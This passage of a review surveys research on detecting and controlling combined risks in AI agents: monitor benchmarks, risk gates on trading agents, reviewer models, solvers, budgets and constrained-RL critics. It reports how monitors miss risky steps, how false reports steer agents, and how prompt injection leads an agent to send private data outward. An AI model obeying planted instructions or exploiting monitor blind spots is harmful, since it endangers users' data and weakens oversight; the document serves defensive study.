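Models also did much worse when they couldn't read what happened after a risky action. Wang and colleagues cut each risky record off just after the first risky action and mixed these shortened records with an equal number of harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught about 161 of the 400 shortened risky records (40%), compared with 87.5% of the full ones. Full records often show consequences or further mistakes that make the risk easier to recognise, but a monitor meant to stop an action has to judge it before these appear.

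Giving the models more time to reason didn't reliably solve this. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised risky full records better without extended reasoning, and GPT-5.5 did worse on its high reasoning setting than on its low one.

False alarms were a serious problem in the other two benchmarks. In Chen and colleagues' simplest test, GPT-5 mini flagged 86% of the risky records but also 83% of the harmless ones. Asking for a more specific answer helped some models. Qwen3-14B wrongly flagged 86% of the harmless records when the only options were safe and unsafe, but only 16% when the options were "harmless" and four broad types of risk. With those five options, it also classified 83% of the risky records correctly.

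Adding a list of risks to the yes-or-no question had slightly increased Qwen's false alarms. Requiring it to name a type of risk seems to have reduced them, perhaps because a vague suspicion was no longer enough to flag a record. But GPT-5.4 mini still flagged 59% of the harmless records when it had to choose a type.

### Delayed risks and longer records

Li and colleagues reported results for delayed risks separately. The last column below follows from their overall accuracy, precision and recall.

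| Model | Unsafe records caught | Accuracy on delayed risks | Safe records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 88% | 98% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 96% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 78% | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 69% | 72% | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 21% | 6% | 29% |
| QwQ-32B | 18% | 10% | 4% |

The models that were good at catching unsafe records overall did even better on delayed risks, while the weaker models did worse on them, so a delay doesn't make a risk harder for every model to detect. The highest scores overstate how well models detect delayed risks, because a model that flags many records will catch many delayed risks too. AgentDoG, a small model trained to monitor agents, flagged most of the safe records.

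GPT-5.4 had the best overall F1 score for detecting unsafe records, at 76.7, but a monitor that called every record unsafe would score 66.4. GPT-5.4 identified how the agent failed in only 13.5% of unsafe records, while people agreed with the official label 67.3% of the time on a sample of 50.

A model can score well on delayed risks without connecting the earlier steps to the later one, because the final action may look dangerous by itself. Researchers could test for this by removing the earlier steps and asking the model again. If it still flags the final action, it didn't need the earlier steps to recognize the risk.

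Chen and colleagues found that longer records didn't make detection harder. Average accuracy was fairly steady for records up to about 22,000 characters and higher for longer ones, and models did better on records with at least 15 steps than on those with five. Chen and colleagues suggest that short records consist mostly of tool descriptions, while longer ones contain more of the agent's behaviour, which makes an unusual action easier to notice.

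This finding applies to a single faulty step at or near the end of a record. In the photo example, a longer record could put hundreds of unrelated steps between shrinking the backup and deleting the originals. The monitor would then have to keep track of an old step that seemed harmless at the time, and extra examples of normal behaviour might not help.

A direct test would use pairs of records that end with the same delete command. In one, the agent has shrunk the photos in the backup, and in the other it has shrunk copies in an unrelated folder. Every step would be permitted in both, and researchers could vary the number of steps between the shrinking and the deletion. A good monitor should flag only the first record. *SciTrace* (2026) describes a safety system for scientific agents that judges whole chains of tool calls. On SciSafetyBench, it caught 78.8% of the unsafe combinations that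 single-step monitors had missed.

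## Trials of prompts, feedback and reviewing models

A developer who wants an agent to consider its actions together can ask a language model to do so. This takes little effort and can work even when nobody has written down the rule that connects the actions. The clearest tests come from forecasting, where anyone can check whether a set of answers is consistent.

### Giving specialists more information

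Kotawala tried several remedies on sets of two to four outcomes, exactly one of which had to happen. Each specialist model estimated the probability of one outcome. With three outcomes, a compositional residual of 0.05 means that the sum of the probabilities differs from 100% by about nine percentage points.

| Remedy | Sets | Average residual before | Average residual after | Sets still above 0.05 |
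|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results for each specialist | 30 | 0.260 | 0.283 | 87% |
| A prompt that states the rule | 30 | 0.260 | 0.066 | 53% |
| A model that merges the answers | 100 | 0.214 | 0.028 | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as planner | 100 | 0.235 | 0.009 | 5% at most |
| GPT-5.5 as planner | 100 | 0.235 | 0 | 0% |

The starting residuals differ because the trials used different sets or different specialists.

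In the search trial, each specialist ran one web search about its own outcome and received the top five results before answering. Searching made 20 of the 30 sets worse. In the worst case, three specialists each estimated the probability that the world's population in mid-2027 would fall within a different range. They all found recent United Nations estimates of about 8.1 to 8.2 billion, and each gave its own range a probability of roughly 70%, for a total of 222%. The searches gave them more evidence about their own outcomes but didn't show them one another's answers.

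That one set accounts for most of the average increase. The average residual rose by only about 0.004 across the other 29 sets, so it's fairer to conclude that searching didn't help than that it did much harm.

Stating the rule worked much better, but it left more than half of the sets above 0.05 and made five of the 30 worse. The effect also varied widely in the larger trial of prompts described earlier. The fullest prompt cut the residual for the largest AI stock-market debut from 0.74 to 0.12, but raised it from 0.10 to 0.26 for the 2026 election for governor of California. It made 18 of the 100 sets worse, most of which had already been close to consistent. An operator would therefore do best to use such a prompt only when the first answers are far from consistent.

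### Letting one model write the final answer

The merging model received the specialists' answers and wrote a single consistent set. This avoids the overshoot that occurs when specialists all revise at once. Merging took only one extra model call, but it left 15 of the 100 sets above 0.05 and made seven worse.

Each planner was a language model with two tools, one for questioning a specialist and one for submitting the final probabilities. It could question the specialists any number of times. GPT-5.5's final probabilities added up to 100% in all 100 sets, whether or not it was told to make them consistent. It made between 6.5 and 7 specialist calls per outcome, or more than 20 for an average set, compared with about three when each specialist answered once.

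Claude Haiku 4.5 came close, with an average residual of 0.009, or 0.004 when it was instructed to be consistent. Its average was 0.113 in the smaller trial described earlier, where it only chose the specialists and wrote their briefings. The two trials also used different specialists and numbers of sets, but the planner's new ability to read and change the answers probably helped.

GPT-5.5, as the planner, judged a set of probabilities jointly every time, which shows that a language model can do so. Kotawala concludes that search, prompting and merging all fail, and that prompts alone never eliminate the inconsistency. The limit in those other trials must therefore have come from the choice of model or from how the developer arranged the work, both of which can change.

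The planner's task, however, was to write down at most four numbers that added up to 100%, which is much easier than controlling the risk of 51 linked stocks. A hundred successes in a row are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. A planner could get a perfect residual by giving every outcome the same probability, so the result doesn't show that its forecasts were good. Most of the events hadn't happened yet, so nobody could score those forecasts.

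Kotawala measured accuracy on questions with known outcomes using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened, where lower is better. Asking a model for all the linked answers at once cut the score by 30%, from 0.220 to 0.153. Asking for them separately and then correcting them by calculation cut it by only 5.5%. Asking for linked answers together therefore seems to make forecasts more accurate as well as more consistent, possibly because a model interprets a question better when it also sees the opposite question. But the questions came from Paleka and colleagues' 2024 benchmark, so the models may have known some of the outcomes from training.

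### Reports on earlier cuts

An agent can also learn about a joint limit by hitting it. Xue tested this with TradeArena, the trading program from the 51-stock experiment. Five models each made 52 weekly decisions about how much to hold in the S&P 500 index, Bitcoin and Ether. A risk gate checked their orders.

Each model went through the year three times. In one run, its prompt included reports on how often the gate had cut or blocked its recent orders, along with rejected orders and trading costs. In another, it received placebo reports with the same headings but made-up figures. In the third, it received no reports.

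Xue measured how far each model's requests differed from what the gate approved. Suppose a model asks for 60% of the account in Bitcoin, 50% in Ether and 30% in the index, and the gate allows at most 35% in each. The gate takes 25 percentage points off Bitcoin and 15 off Ether, so the calibration gap is 0.40. Dividing this by the total the model asked for, 1.40, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a calibration score of 0.71. (If the model asks for less than 100% in total, the formula divides by 1 instead.)

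This score measures agreement with the gate, not good judgement about the whole portfolio. A model that proposes no positions gets a perfect score, and so does one that proposes 35% in Bitcoin and 35% in Ether, even if the two rise and fall together.

The table gives the average gap in the last part of the year and the return for the whole year:

| Model | Gap: true reports | Gap: placebo | Gap: no reports | Return: true reports | Return: placebo | Return: no reports |
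|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 | −23.2% | −30.6% | −31.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.53 | −30.8% | −20.9% | −24.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −12.5% | −27.4% | −30.6% |
| GLM-5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 | −30.6% | −30.5% | −29.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.62 | −16.9% | −27.4% | −26.6% |

The gap was smaller with true reports than with no reports for every model except Kimi. It averaged 0.47 with true reports, 0.53 with placebo reports and 0.57 with none. Much of the difference comes from Gemini, without which the averages are 0.53, 0.56 and 0.57.

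When they received true reports, all five models improved their calibration scores over the year. Claude's rose from 0.51 to 0.67. Xue takes the improvement as a sign that the models learned from the reports. But part of it would probably have happened without them, because the models asked for less at the end of the year than at the start in all 15 runs, including the five with no reports.

The models' week-to-week reactions are also hard to interpret. After the gate cut Gemini's orders, Gemini's total request was smaller the following week 75% of the time, compared with 49% for Kimi. But the gate tends to act in weeks when a model's total request is unusually large, and such a request is likely to be followed by a smaller one even if the reports have no effect on the model.

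The models still needed the gate after nine months of true reports. It intervened in all 13 weeks of the year's first quarter for every model, and in the last quarter it intervened in nine weeks for Gemini and ten for each of the others.

### Better calibration without better returns

Every run lost money. GPT-5.5, Kimi and Claude lost less with true reports than with none, but GLM-5 lost 1.2 percentage points more and Gemini lost 6.2 points more, even though Gemini's requests moved closest to the gate's limits.

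These differences may be mostly luck, since each return in the table comes from a single run. When Xue ran Gemini with true reports again for a later experiment, it lost 19.9%, compared with 30.8% in the first run. That 10.9-point difference is larger than most of the differences between true reports and no reports. The amount Gemini asked for late in the year was much more stable, at 0.61 times the account in the first run and 0.64 in the second. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how reports affect a model's requests than about how they affect its profits.

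A model with three assets also has little chance to reason about a large portfolio. Xue repeated the comparison with 51 stocks in the replays of the 2022 fall in technology shares and the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. True reports raised Gemini's calibration score from 0.14 to 0.44 in the first replay and from 0.18 to 0.40 in the second. They changed the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude and DeepSeek V4 Pro by less than 0.03. The models had little time to learn because each replay had only 12 decisions, but the results give no reason to expect feedback alone to fix their reasoning about a large portfolio.

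### Obeying false alarms

An agent that responds to reports will also respond to false ones. Xue sent GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude false reports that the gate had repeatedly cut and blocked their orders and that their trading costs were high. Late in the year, Gemini asked for 21% less than it had with true reports, Claude for 10% less and GPT-5.5 for 4% less. GPT-5.5's reduction is too small to mean much, because its two runs with true reports differed by about as much.

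GPT-5.5 and Claude each lost about nine percentage points more with the false reports than with the true ones, while Gemini did slightly better with the false ones. Returns varied so much between identical runs that the change in the models' requests is again the more reliable evidence. The false reports also probably exaggerated a real problem more than they invented one, since the gate did cut these models' orders in most weeks.

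Even so, faulty reporting software or anyone able to edit the reports could steer an agent. This experiment didn't test reports that wrongly gave the all-clear, which would usually be more dangerous than reports that made an agent too cautious.

### Models that review a whole plan

A developer can leave the agent unchanged and have another model review its work. A reviewer has an obvious advantage if it receives the whole plan and has no other job. In a team of agents with a shared budget, for example, one agent could track the running total and be allowed to refuse purchases.

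However, the reviewer has to check everything that matters. In the travel trials described earlier, a revision step that considered only the budget broke other rules.

Xue tested the same five trading models as auditors of trading records. Their tasks included finding the gate's edits, recognising partly filled orders, and toning down claims that the evidence didn't support. The models scored between 76% and 88% on the standard tasks, and between 74% and 80% on tasks designed to lead them into mistakes such as overstating profits. They were often good at finding mechanical problems, but were less reliable when misleading wording encouraged overclaiming. These audits took place after the trades, so they don't show how many bad combinations the models would have stopped in time.

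### Reviewers with the same blind spots

A reviewer adds little protection if it misses the same problems as the agent. Suppose an agent overlooks a conflict in 10% of its plans, and a reviewer working alone would also overlook 10%. If their errors are independent, both miss the conflict in only 1% of plans. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss it in 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%, of plans. The reviewer then catches 45% of the conflicts the agent missed, compared with 90% when the errors are independent.

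In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly models trade. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied a stock's recent trend, its volatility, analysts' opinions and its price relative to its true value. A sensible trader buys when the price is below the true value, so the researchers estimated and removed each model's response to the difference between the two. They then compared what was left across all 21 pairs of models.

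These remaining reactions were more similar in pairs of more capable models. Whether both models came from the same developer made no statistically significant difference. Both findings are tentative because each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the comparisons aren't independent. Seven models are also too few to rule out a moderate effect of sharing a developer.

Ross and colleagues calculated how much averaging several models would help. The variance of one model's remaining reactions was 0.021. At the correlation they measured between models, averaging eight would cut this to about 0.011, compared with about 0.003 if the models were independent. Adding more models cannot bring it below 0.010, about half of the original variance. Most of the reduction therefore comes from the first few models.

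These reactions aren't all errors, since a model may have a good reason to respond to a trend. The study also compared how much the models traded, not which problems they missed. Its results make it plausible that reviewing models share blind spots, but they don't measure whether this happens.

Models can also go wrong together because they receive the same bad information. Ross and colleagues simulated markets in which language models were some or all of the traders. With mixed, generic commentary, the models' orders always moved the price towards its true value. When every trader instead received comments that the displayed value was 25–30% too high, the orders went in the right direction only 68% of the time for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When language models were the only traders, prices ended five to seven times further from the true value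 than in the baseline. The comments told the models to trade on the lower figure, so some of this may be obedience more than bad judgement.

Each simulated market used only one language model, so the experiment can't show whether a mixture of models would have done better. But all three models were vulnerable, which suggests that using a different model as the reviewer may not help if it receives the same misleading document as the agent. Giving the reviewer its own source of information might help more.

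Mixing models is still a reasonable precaution if they review each other's work. Dividing the work among models without such review made Kotawala's forecasts less consistent. A weaker reviewer might share fewer of a strong agent's habits, but it would also miss problems that a stronger reviewer would catch.

Deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input, offers a more independent check. A program that adds up an agent's holdings gets the same total regardless of market commentary or the agent's reasoning. It would have flagged GPT-5.5's proposal to put 160% of the account in two Alphabet share classes. If the proposal had been 8% in each, the program would also have needed data showing that both share classes belong to one company. A language model could supply that fact and leave the addition to the program.

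## Trials of computed checks, limits and trained risk critics

A language model can state a rule that covers several judgments together and still break it, so some developers leave the joint calculation to software outside the model. For inconsistent probabilities, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand.

### Moving probabilities to the nearest coherent set

Kotawala repaired inconsistent forecasts by projection, which replaces them with the nearest coherent set. The four forecasts of the largest AI stock-market debut add up to 2.50, so projection subtracts 0.375 from each to bring the total to 1.

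The lowest of the four forecasts was 0.39, so subtracting 0.375 left it just above zero. If the forecasts had been 0.30, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.74, which also add up to 2.50, the same subtraction would have left the first at −0.075. The software would instead set that forecast to zero and take the excess from the other three. Those add up to 2.20, so each would fall by 0.40, leaving 0.33, 0.33 and 0.34.

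Rules that only set limits need a different correction. Suppose a model gives event A a 50% chance, event B a 60% chance, and both together a 70% chance. In the nearest coherent set, A rises to 60% and the chance of both falls to 60%. If several limits apply at once, the software corrects the answers for each rule in turn and repeats the cycle until the answers settle.

Projection took about a millisecond per set and needed no further model calls. It removed the inconsistency from all 100 sets in the merging trial. GPT-5.5, used as a planner, did equally well but needed far more specialist calls.

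If the true probabilities obey the rule, projection never moves the set of forecasts as a whole further from them. Suppose two specialists each give their own candidate a 60% chance in a two-way race, and the true chances are 70% and 30%. Projection lowers both forecasts to 50%. The sum of the squared errors falls from 0.10 to 0.08, although the forecast for the stronger candidate gets worse.

The gains in accuracy were small. Projection lowered the Brier score by 0.014 for an event and its opposite, by 0.008 for two events and the chance of both, and by 0.005 for sets with exactly one winner. For two events and the chance of either, the score rose by 0.003, which was not statistically significant. Kotawala attributes the rise to some recorded outcomes in that group that broke the rule the software assumed.

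Projection can make forecasts less accurate when the rule is wrong. Suppose three listed candidates each have a 20% chance of winning, an unlisted fourth has 40%, and the forecasts for the listed three are correct. Software that assumes one of the three must win will raise each of their forecasts from 20% to 33%.

Kotawala recommends repairing a set only when its residual is above about 0.15, or above 0.22 if each alert means extra work for somebody. By his figures, the lower threshold flags 25% of bets and catches 91% of the harmful ones, with false alarms on 3% of the rest. These rates look too good if harm means lost money. They imply that a harmful bet has a bigger residual than a less harmful one at least 88% of the time, but for bets with large losses this was true only 77.5% of the time. The rates fit much better when harm is measured by the Brier score, but that is an easier test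 because the residual and the Brier score are mathematically linked.

### Detecting contradictions that persist

A single large residual could be a fluke, because each of Kotawala's models answered every question eight times with some randomness. So he also designed a running test. Its score starts at 1, rises when a set of answers is more inconsistent than chance could explain, and otherwise falls. If a forecaster is coherent, the score has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever reaching 10,000, so an operator can check it after every set without causing extra false alarms.

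When Kotawala ran the test on individual models, Llama 3.3 70B reached a score of 10,000 after 16 sets, GPT-5.4 nano after 177 and GPT-5.4 mini after 422. Claude Haiku 4.5 never reached it in 603 sets, but this doesn't prove that Claude was coherent. The test allows for the largest random variation that eight answers could produce, so the total of a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite would have to miss 100% by about 35 points repeatedly before the score tended to rise.

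### Leaving the joint choice to a solver

An agent also has to choose actions that fit together, which a solver can do. For the earlier $900 weekend trip, a language model would list the flights, hotels and activities with their prices, along with the rules: one flight, one hotel that accepts dogs, and a total of at most $900. The solver then searches the combinations and either returns the best one or proves that none satisfies the rules. It would consider the trip with a $350 flight and a $330 hotel, which dividing the budget in advance would have ruled out.

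*CRAFT* (2026), a study of route planning, describes two ways to divide the work. The model can translate a request into a standard form for an existing planning program, which handles only the kinds of constraint its developers anticipated. Or the model can write the planning code itself, which lets it express new constraints but gives it more chances to make mistakes. Either way, the model doesn't have to find the plan unaided. When GPT-4 tried to do that on TravelPlanner, it succeeded on only 0.6% of the tasks.

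The solver depends on the model to translate the request correctly. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) lists inaccurate extraction of information from ordinary language as a weakness of solver-based planners. If a traveller asks for a hotel near the station and the model leaves this out, the solver will plan without that requirement. Some systems send the solver's errors back to the model so that it can correct the input, but a missing requirement may not cause any error.

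A model can identify the constraints on a plan and still fail to meet them. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) reports a test in which two models used feedback to help identify the constraints in 50 TravelPlanner requests. Qwen3-4B identified every constraint in 84% of cases, but only 16% of its final plans passed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified every constraint in 86% of cases, and 90% of its final plans passed. A solver would probably help Qwen much more than DeepSeek, because Qwen usually identified the constraints but rarely produced a plan that met them.

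Investment optimisers divide the work in a similar way. *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes a system of 44 agents. One agent assesses the economy, and others each use its assessment to forecast the return and volatility of one asset class. Another agent estimates the covariances. Twenty-one agents then build competing portfolios, most of them with standard formulas or optimisers, and a final agent combines the results. The asset-class agents can work in isolation because they only supply forecasts, and the later steps account for how the assets move together.

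In a March 2026 run with 18 asset classes, the system produced a portfolio with an expected return of 6.9% and a volatility of 7.5%. From 1996 to 2026, that portfolio's worst fall would have been 25.6%, compared with 34.3% for a standard mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds. Ang and colleagues stress that this was a single run, not a proper historical test, and that the smaller fall came from holding fewer shares. The smaller fall is therefore not evidence that the agents' forecasts improved the portfolio.

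Optimisers handle duplicate holdings well, but they can magnify small forecast errors. Suppose an optimiser that balances expected return against variance would put 8% of an account in Alphabet if only one share class existed. Given two classes with equal volatility, the same expected return and a correlation of 0.994, it puts 4% in each. But if the forecast returns are 5.0% for one class and 4.9% for the other, it puts 17% of the account in the first and bets 9% on a fall in the second. If it cannot bet on falling prices, it puts 8% in the first class and nothing in the second. Developers therefore usually combine optimisers with limits.

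### Limits and budgets that count every action

A global constraint check tests the whole set of actions against a joint rule before the next action goes through. A risk gate can make such checks, but many of its limits apply to one order at a time. In *Agentic Trading*, a survey of 185 studies, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) list typical checks a gate makes before a trade, including a maximum order size, a cap on borrowing and a list of permitted investments. They recommend deterministic controls that the model cannot bypass.

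A limit on each stock doesn't prevent a portfolio from depending on a single industry. Suppose a gate allows at most 8% in any one stock, and an agent puts 8% in each of twelve banks. If each bank's shares have a volatility of 30% and every pair has a correlation of 0.8, the account's volatility is 26%. With twelve uncorrelated stocks of the same volatility, it would be 8%. The gate would approve both portfolios. Adding a 15% limit on the account's volatility would still allow the uncorrelated stocks but would require cutting the bank holdings by about two-fifths.

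A shared spending cap also has to count actions that are still in progress. Suppose three sub-agents share a remaining budget of $10, and each makes a request that could cost $6. If the gate compares each request only with money already spent, it may approve all three before the first bill arrives. If it sets aside $6 when it approves the first request, only $4 remains and it blocks the other two. This would prevent the kind of failure in Khan's catalogue where several sub-agents each saw the same money as unspent.

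Privacy budgets apply the same idea to information. Differential privacy protects people in a database by adding random noise to query answers, and a number, ε (epsilon), measures how much an answer can reveal. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. These factors multiply across queries, so the ε values add up, a rule called basic composition. Fifty queries at ε = 0.1 add up to ε = 5, so the probability of any given set of fifty answers can change by a factor of up to e^5, or about 148.

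An agent that judged each query separately would see a harmless 0.1 every time. A gate with a total budget of 1 would stop it after ten queries. A more precise formula lowers the total for fifty queries from 5 to about 3.9, but adds roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance that the guarantee fails.

### Estimating and pricing the cost still to come

The gates described so far count what an agent has done and what it proposes to do next. An aggregate-risk critic also estimates the cost of the steps that will follow. The usual mathematical setting is a constrained Markov decision process, in which every action brings some reward and some cost and changes the situation for the next action. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) states the goal in its standard form:

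maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

R is the total reward over the whole task, C is the total cost, E means the average over many runs, and d is the cap. The cost can be money, or a score for risk or side effects.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training two critics alongside the agent, one to estimate future reward from a given situation and the other to estimate future cost. Suppose total cost is capped at 10 and the agent has used 6. It can take an action that adds 1, after which the cost critic expects a further 5, or one that adds 2, after which the critic expects a further 1. Judged in isolation, the first action has the lower cost, but it brings the expected total to 12, which is over the cap, while the second brings it to 9.

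Training enforces the cap by putting a price λ (lambda) on cost, so that the agent maximises

E[R] − λ × (E[C] − d)

The training program raises the price when the average cost is above the cap and lowers it when the average is below, though never to less than zero:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))

Here η (eta) sets how quickly λ changes. If λ is 0.5, η is 0.1, the cap is 10 and the average cost is 14, λ rises to 0.9. If the agent then becomes more careful and the average cost falls to 8, λ drops to 0.7. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies this method to robots and explains its advantage over a fixed penalty, which someone has to guess in advance. If the guess is too low, a large enough reward can still make it worthwhile to exceed the cap.

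A penalty discourages violations but can't rule them out. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compares a learned penalty with a hard override in simulated control tasks, such as keeping a pendulum or a small drone stable. The override prevented every violation by design. With the penalty alone, the final pendulum controller broke the limit 43% of the time on average, though this varied widely between training runs. The final drone controller broke it 59% of the time. These controllers weren't language models, but the results are a good reason to keep a hard limit even after training an agent to be careful.

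### Rare disasters and a shared risk budget

A cap on average harm can also allow rare disasters. Suppose an agent causes no harm in 99 runs out of 100 and 500 units of harm in the remaining one. Its average is 5, the same as an agent that causes 5 units every time, and both are below a cap of 10. The average over the worst 5% of runs is 100 for the first agent and 5 for the second, so it distinguishes them.

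Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, apply a similar measure to language-model agents. Their system gives the agent one risk budget for a whole task. When the agent proposes an action, the system

- samples several possible results of the action;
- scores each result for risk, using fixed rules and a language model;
- averages the worst results, giving the highest scores the most weight;
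- compares this average with what remains of the budget.

If the average fits within the remaining budget, the system allows the action and subtracts its actual risk score from the budget. Otherwise, the system rejects the action and asks for another. After a few failed attempts, it gives a safe standard reply and ends the task.

Pan and colleagues tested this mainly against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent. The table gives average results for four models when the attacker put the instructions directly into the user's request:

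| Version of the system | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Full system | 45.2% |
| Without modelling how earlier steps affect later ones | 57.2% |
| Without extra weight on the highest scores | 62.5% |
| With one sampled result instead of several | 75.5% |
| With the average of all results instead of the worst | 78.9% |
| Without the shared budget | 85.5% |
| No defence | 76.9% |

The results strongly support measuring the worst outcomes instead of the average, but they are weaker evidence for sharing one budget across steps. Without the budget, the system did no better than having no defence, which suggests that it stopped blocking actions altogether. A fairer comparison would replace the shared budget with a separate limit on each step. The best evidence for considering the steps together is the rise from 45.2% to 57.2%.

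The system also doesn't look as far ahead as the kind of critic described above. Its budget check includes the risk already used and the estimated risk of the next step, but not the risk of later steps. Sampling can also miss rare outcomes. If an action has a 1% chance of disaster, twenty samples will include at least one disaster only 18% of the time.

*DreamGuard* (2026) comes closer to an aggregate-risk critic. Before each action, a trained model predicts how the action would change the situation, then gives separate scores for immediate danger and for risk that has built up over earlier steps. Such a monitor could connect a shrunken backup in the morning with the deletion of the original photos in the afternoon.

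A critic's score still needs a threshold for accepting a run. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) combines the scores for all the steps of a run into one and sets the threshold using earlier runs with known results. It also explains that checking the final answer isn't enough, because an agent could send a customer's records to the wrong company and still answer the user's question perfectly. However, the method limits average risk over many runs, so a rare disaster could again go unnoticed.

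### Training agents to keep within a budget

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained language models to limit how many steps, tool calls or tokens they used. The agents completed requests in simulated phone apps or moved around a simple grid world, and every prompt included the total budget and the amount left.

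This information wasn't enough without training. With a budget of 36 steps, the larger of the two original Qwen3.5 models finished only 37% of the app tasks in time, and the smaller one finished 19%. Most of the training methods that penalised overspending improved on this. The trained agents also planned differently depending on the budget, making about 1.9 tool calls per step when they had 10 steps and 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32.

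Lamb and colleagues point out another weakness of a cap on average resource use when budgets vary. Suppose half of the tasks have a budget of 10 steps and half have 30. An agent that always takes 18 steps stays below the average budget of 20 but exceeds every 10-step budget. The team therefore trained a separate penalty on resource use for each budget size.

The table compares some of the methods by how far, on average, their success within budget fell short of the best method at each budget size:

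| What happened when an agent overspent in training | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Learned price on how often, plus a penalty for how much | 2.9 points |
| No reward for the run | 3.3 points |
| A fixed negative reward | 6.0 points |
| Learned price on how often, with no penalty for how much | 7.5 points |
| The run stopped at the limit | 7.6 points |

Giving no reward worked almost as well as the best learned penalty and was much simpler. It also worked better than stopping the run at the limit, perhaps because the agents could learn from what they did after overspending. This suggests developers should sometimes let agents overspend during training, where it does no damage, and enforce the limit only in real use. No method kept every run within budget. The fixed negative reward usually produced the fewest overspent runs, but the agents also finished fewer tasks.

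A developer can also swap the goal and the constraint. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) describes a method that minimises cost while keeping reliability at a level the user chooses. Tokens and steps are easy to count, but a critic that estimates the chance of leaking private data has to learn from much scarcer and less certain examples.

### Capabilities that are dangerous only together

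Some checks look for dangerous combinations without adding up costs. *Unsafe Only in Combination*, a paper from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, gives the example of an agent that can read a stranger's message, access a private database and send data outside the company. Each capability is useful, but together they let the stranger write a message that instructs the agent to send out the private data.

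The paper introduces a test that compares versions of the same task with different combinations of capabilities, to measure how much risk combining them adds to their separate risks. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time when the agent has any one of the three capabilities, 3% with any two and 40% with all three. Adding the three separate risks gives 3%. Each of the three pairs adds one more point, which brings the total to 6%. The other 34 points appear only when the agent has all three capabilities, so tests of single capabilities or pairs would miss most of the danger.

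The accompanying shield stores a weight for each dangerous combination. When a tool call would complete one, the shield searches for the smallest change that makes the call safe. Across three sets of tasks, it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 27.03% to 1.18%, and it preserved more of the agents' usefulness than defences that track data flow.

Tracking data is still a good way to catch some combinations. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a list of permitted destinations to every piece of data. When an agent combines two pieces, the result may go only to destinations on both lists. If a salary file may go only to the user's screen and internal email, and a supplier list may also go to external email, a document made from both can't go to external email. A summary of the salary file has the same restrictions as the file. The method depends on correct initial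 lists and works only for data that passes through the monitoring software.

### Finding the rules that connect actions

All these checks need somebody to specify what connects the actions. Kotawala acknowledges that his comparison favoured projection, because the software received the exact rule while the language models had to work it out from text. His method suits systems whose components label their outputs in a standard form. When the links appear only in an agent's free-form notes, a person or program has to find them first.

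Listing combinations of tools by hand quickly becomes impractical, because an agent with 20 tools has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) tested whether a language model could find logical links between questions on the prediction market Polymarket. The model was a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which is far behind today's best models.

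The researchers first asked the model to list the possible results of 128 election markets, in each of which exactly one of several outcomes had to happen. It gave readable answers for 124 markets and got 101 of those right (81%). It did poorly on long lists, so for the next test they reduced each large market to its four most traded outcomes plus "anything else".

They then asked about every pair of 305 markets tied to the 2024 US elections, a total of 46,360 pairs:

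| Stage | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Tested | 46,360 |
| Unreadable or inconsistent answer | 4,727 |
| Model called them independent | 40,057 |
| Model called them linked | 1,576 |
| Passed a software check for an exact link | 374 |
| Confirmed by hand | 13 |

Fewer than 1% of the links the model reported met the researchers' definition. Some of the others came from confusing the popular vote with the electoral college, or the Senate with the House. But the definition was very strict, because the researchers were looking for bets with a guaranteed profit. It excluded pairs that only tend to go together, such as the winner of a swing state and the winner of the presidency. An agent trying to avoid betting twice on the same candidate should count those as linked.

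The hand check also can't show how many real links the model missed among the 40,057 pairs it labeled independent. For a risk gate, missed links may be more serious than false ones, because they leave a risk uncontrolled rather than making the agent needlessly cautious.

Models can also learn constraints from examples. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats writing text as a constrained decision process, in which each word is an action, and infers the constraints from demonstrations. People then don't have to write every rule, but a learned constraint is harder to inspect than a spending cap. Xia and colleagues recommend that when a language model turns a written policy into code, developers test the code on a fixed set of cases instead of trusting the model's description of it.

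Some constraints are hard to specify because nobody has stated them. In *TREK* (2026), a travel benchmark, the best agent, GPT-5.6, produced physically possible plans for 86.3% of the solvable tasks but met all the traveller's stated and unstated needs in only 50.7%. A solver could fix many impossible schedules, but it couldn't account for unstated preferences, such as a traveller with a bad knee preferring a hotel with a lift.

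### Good actions blocked and bad ones prevented

A gate that blocks everything prevents all harm but is useless. Pan and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark where attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

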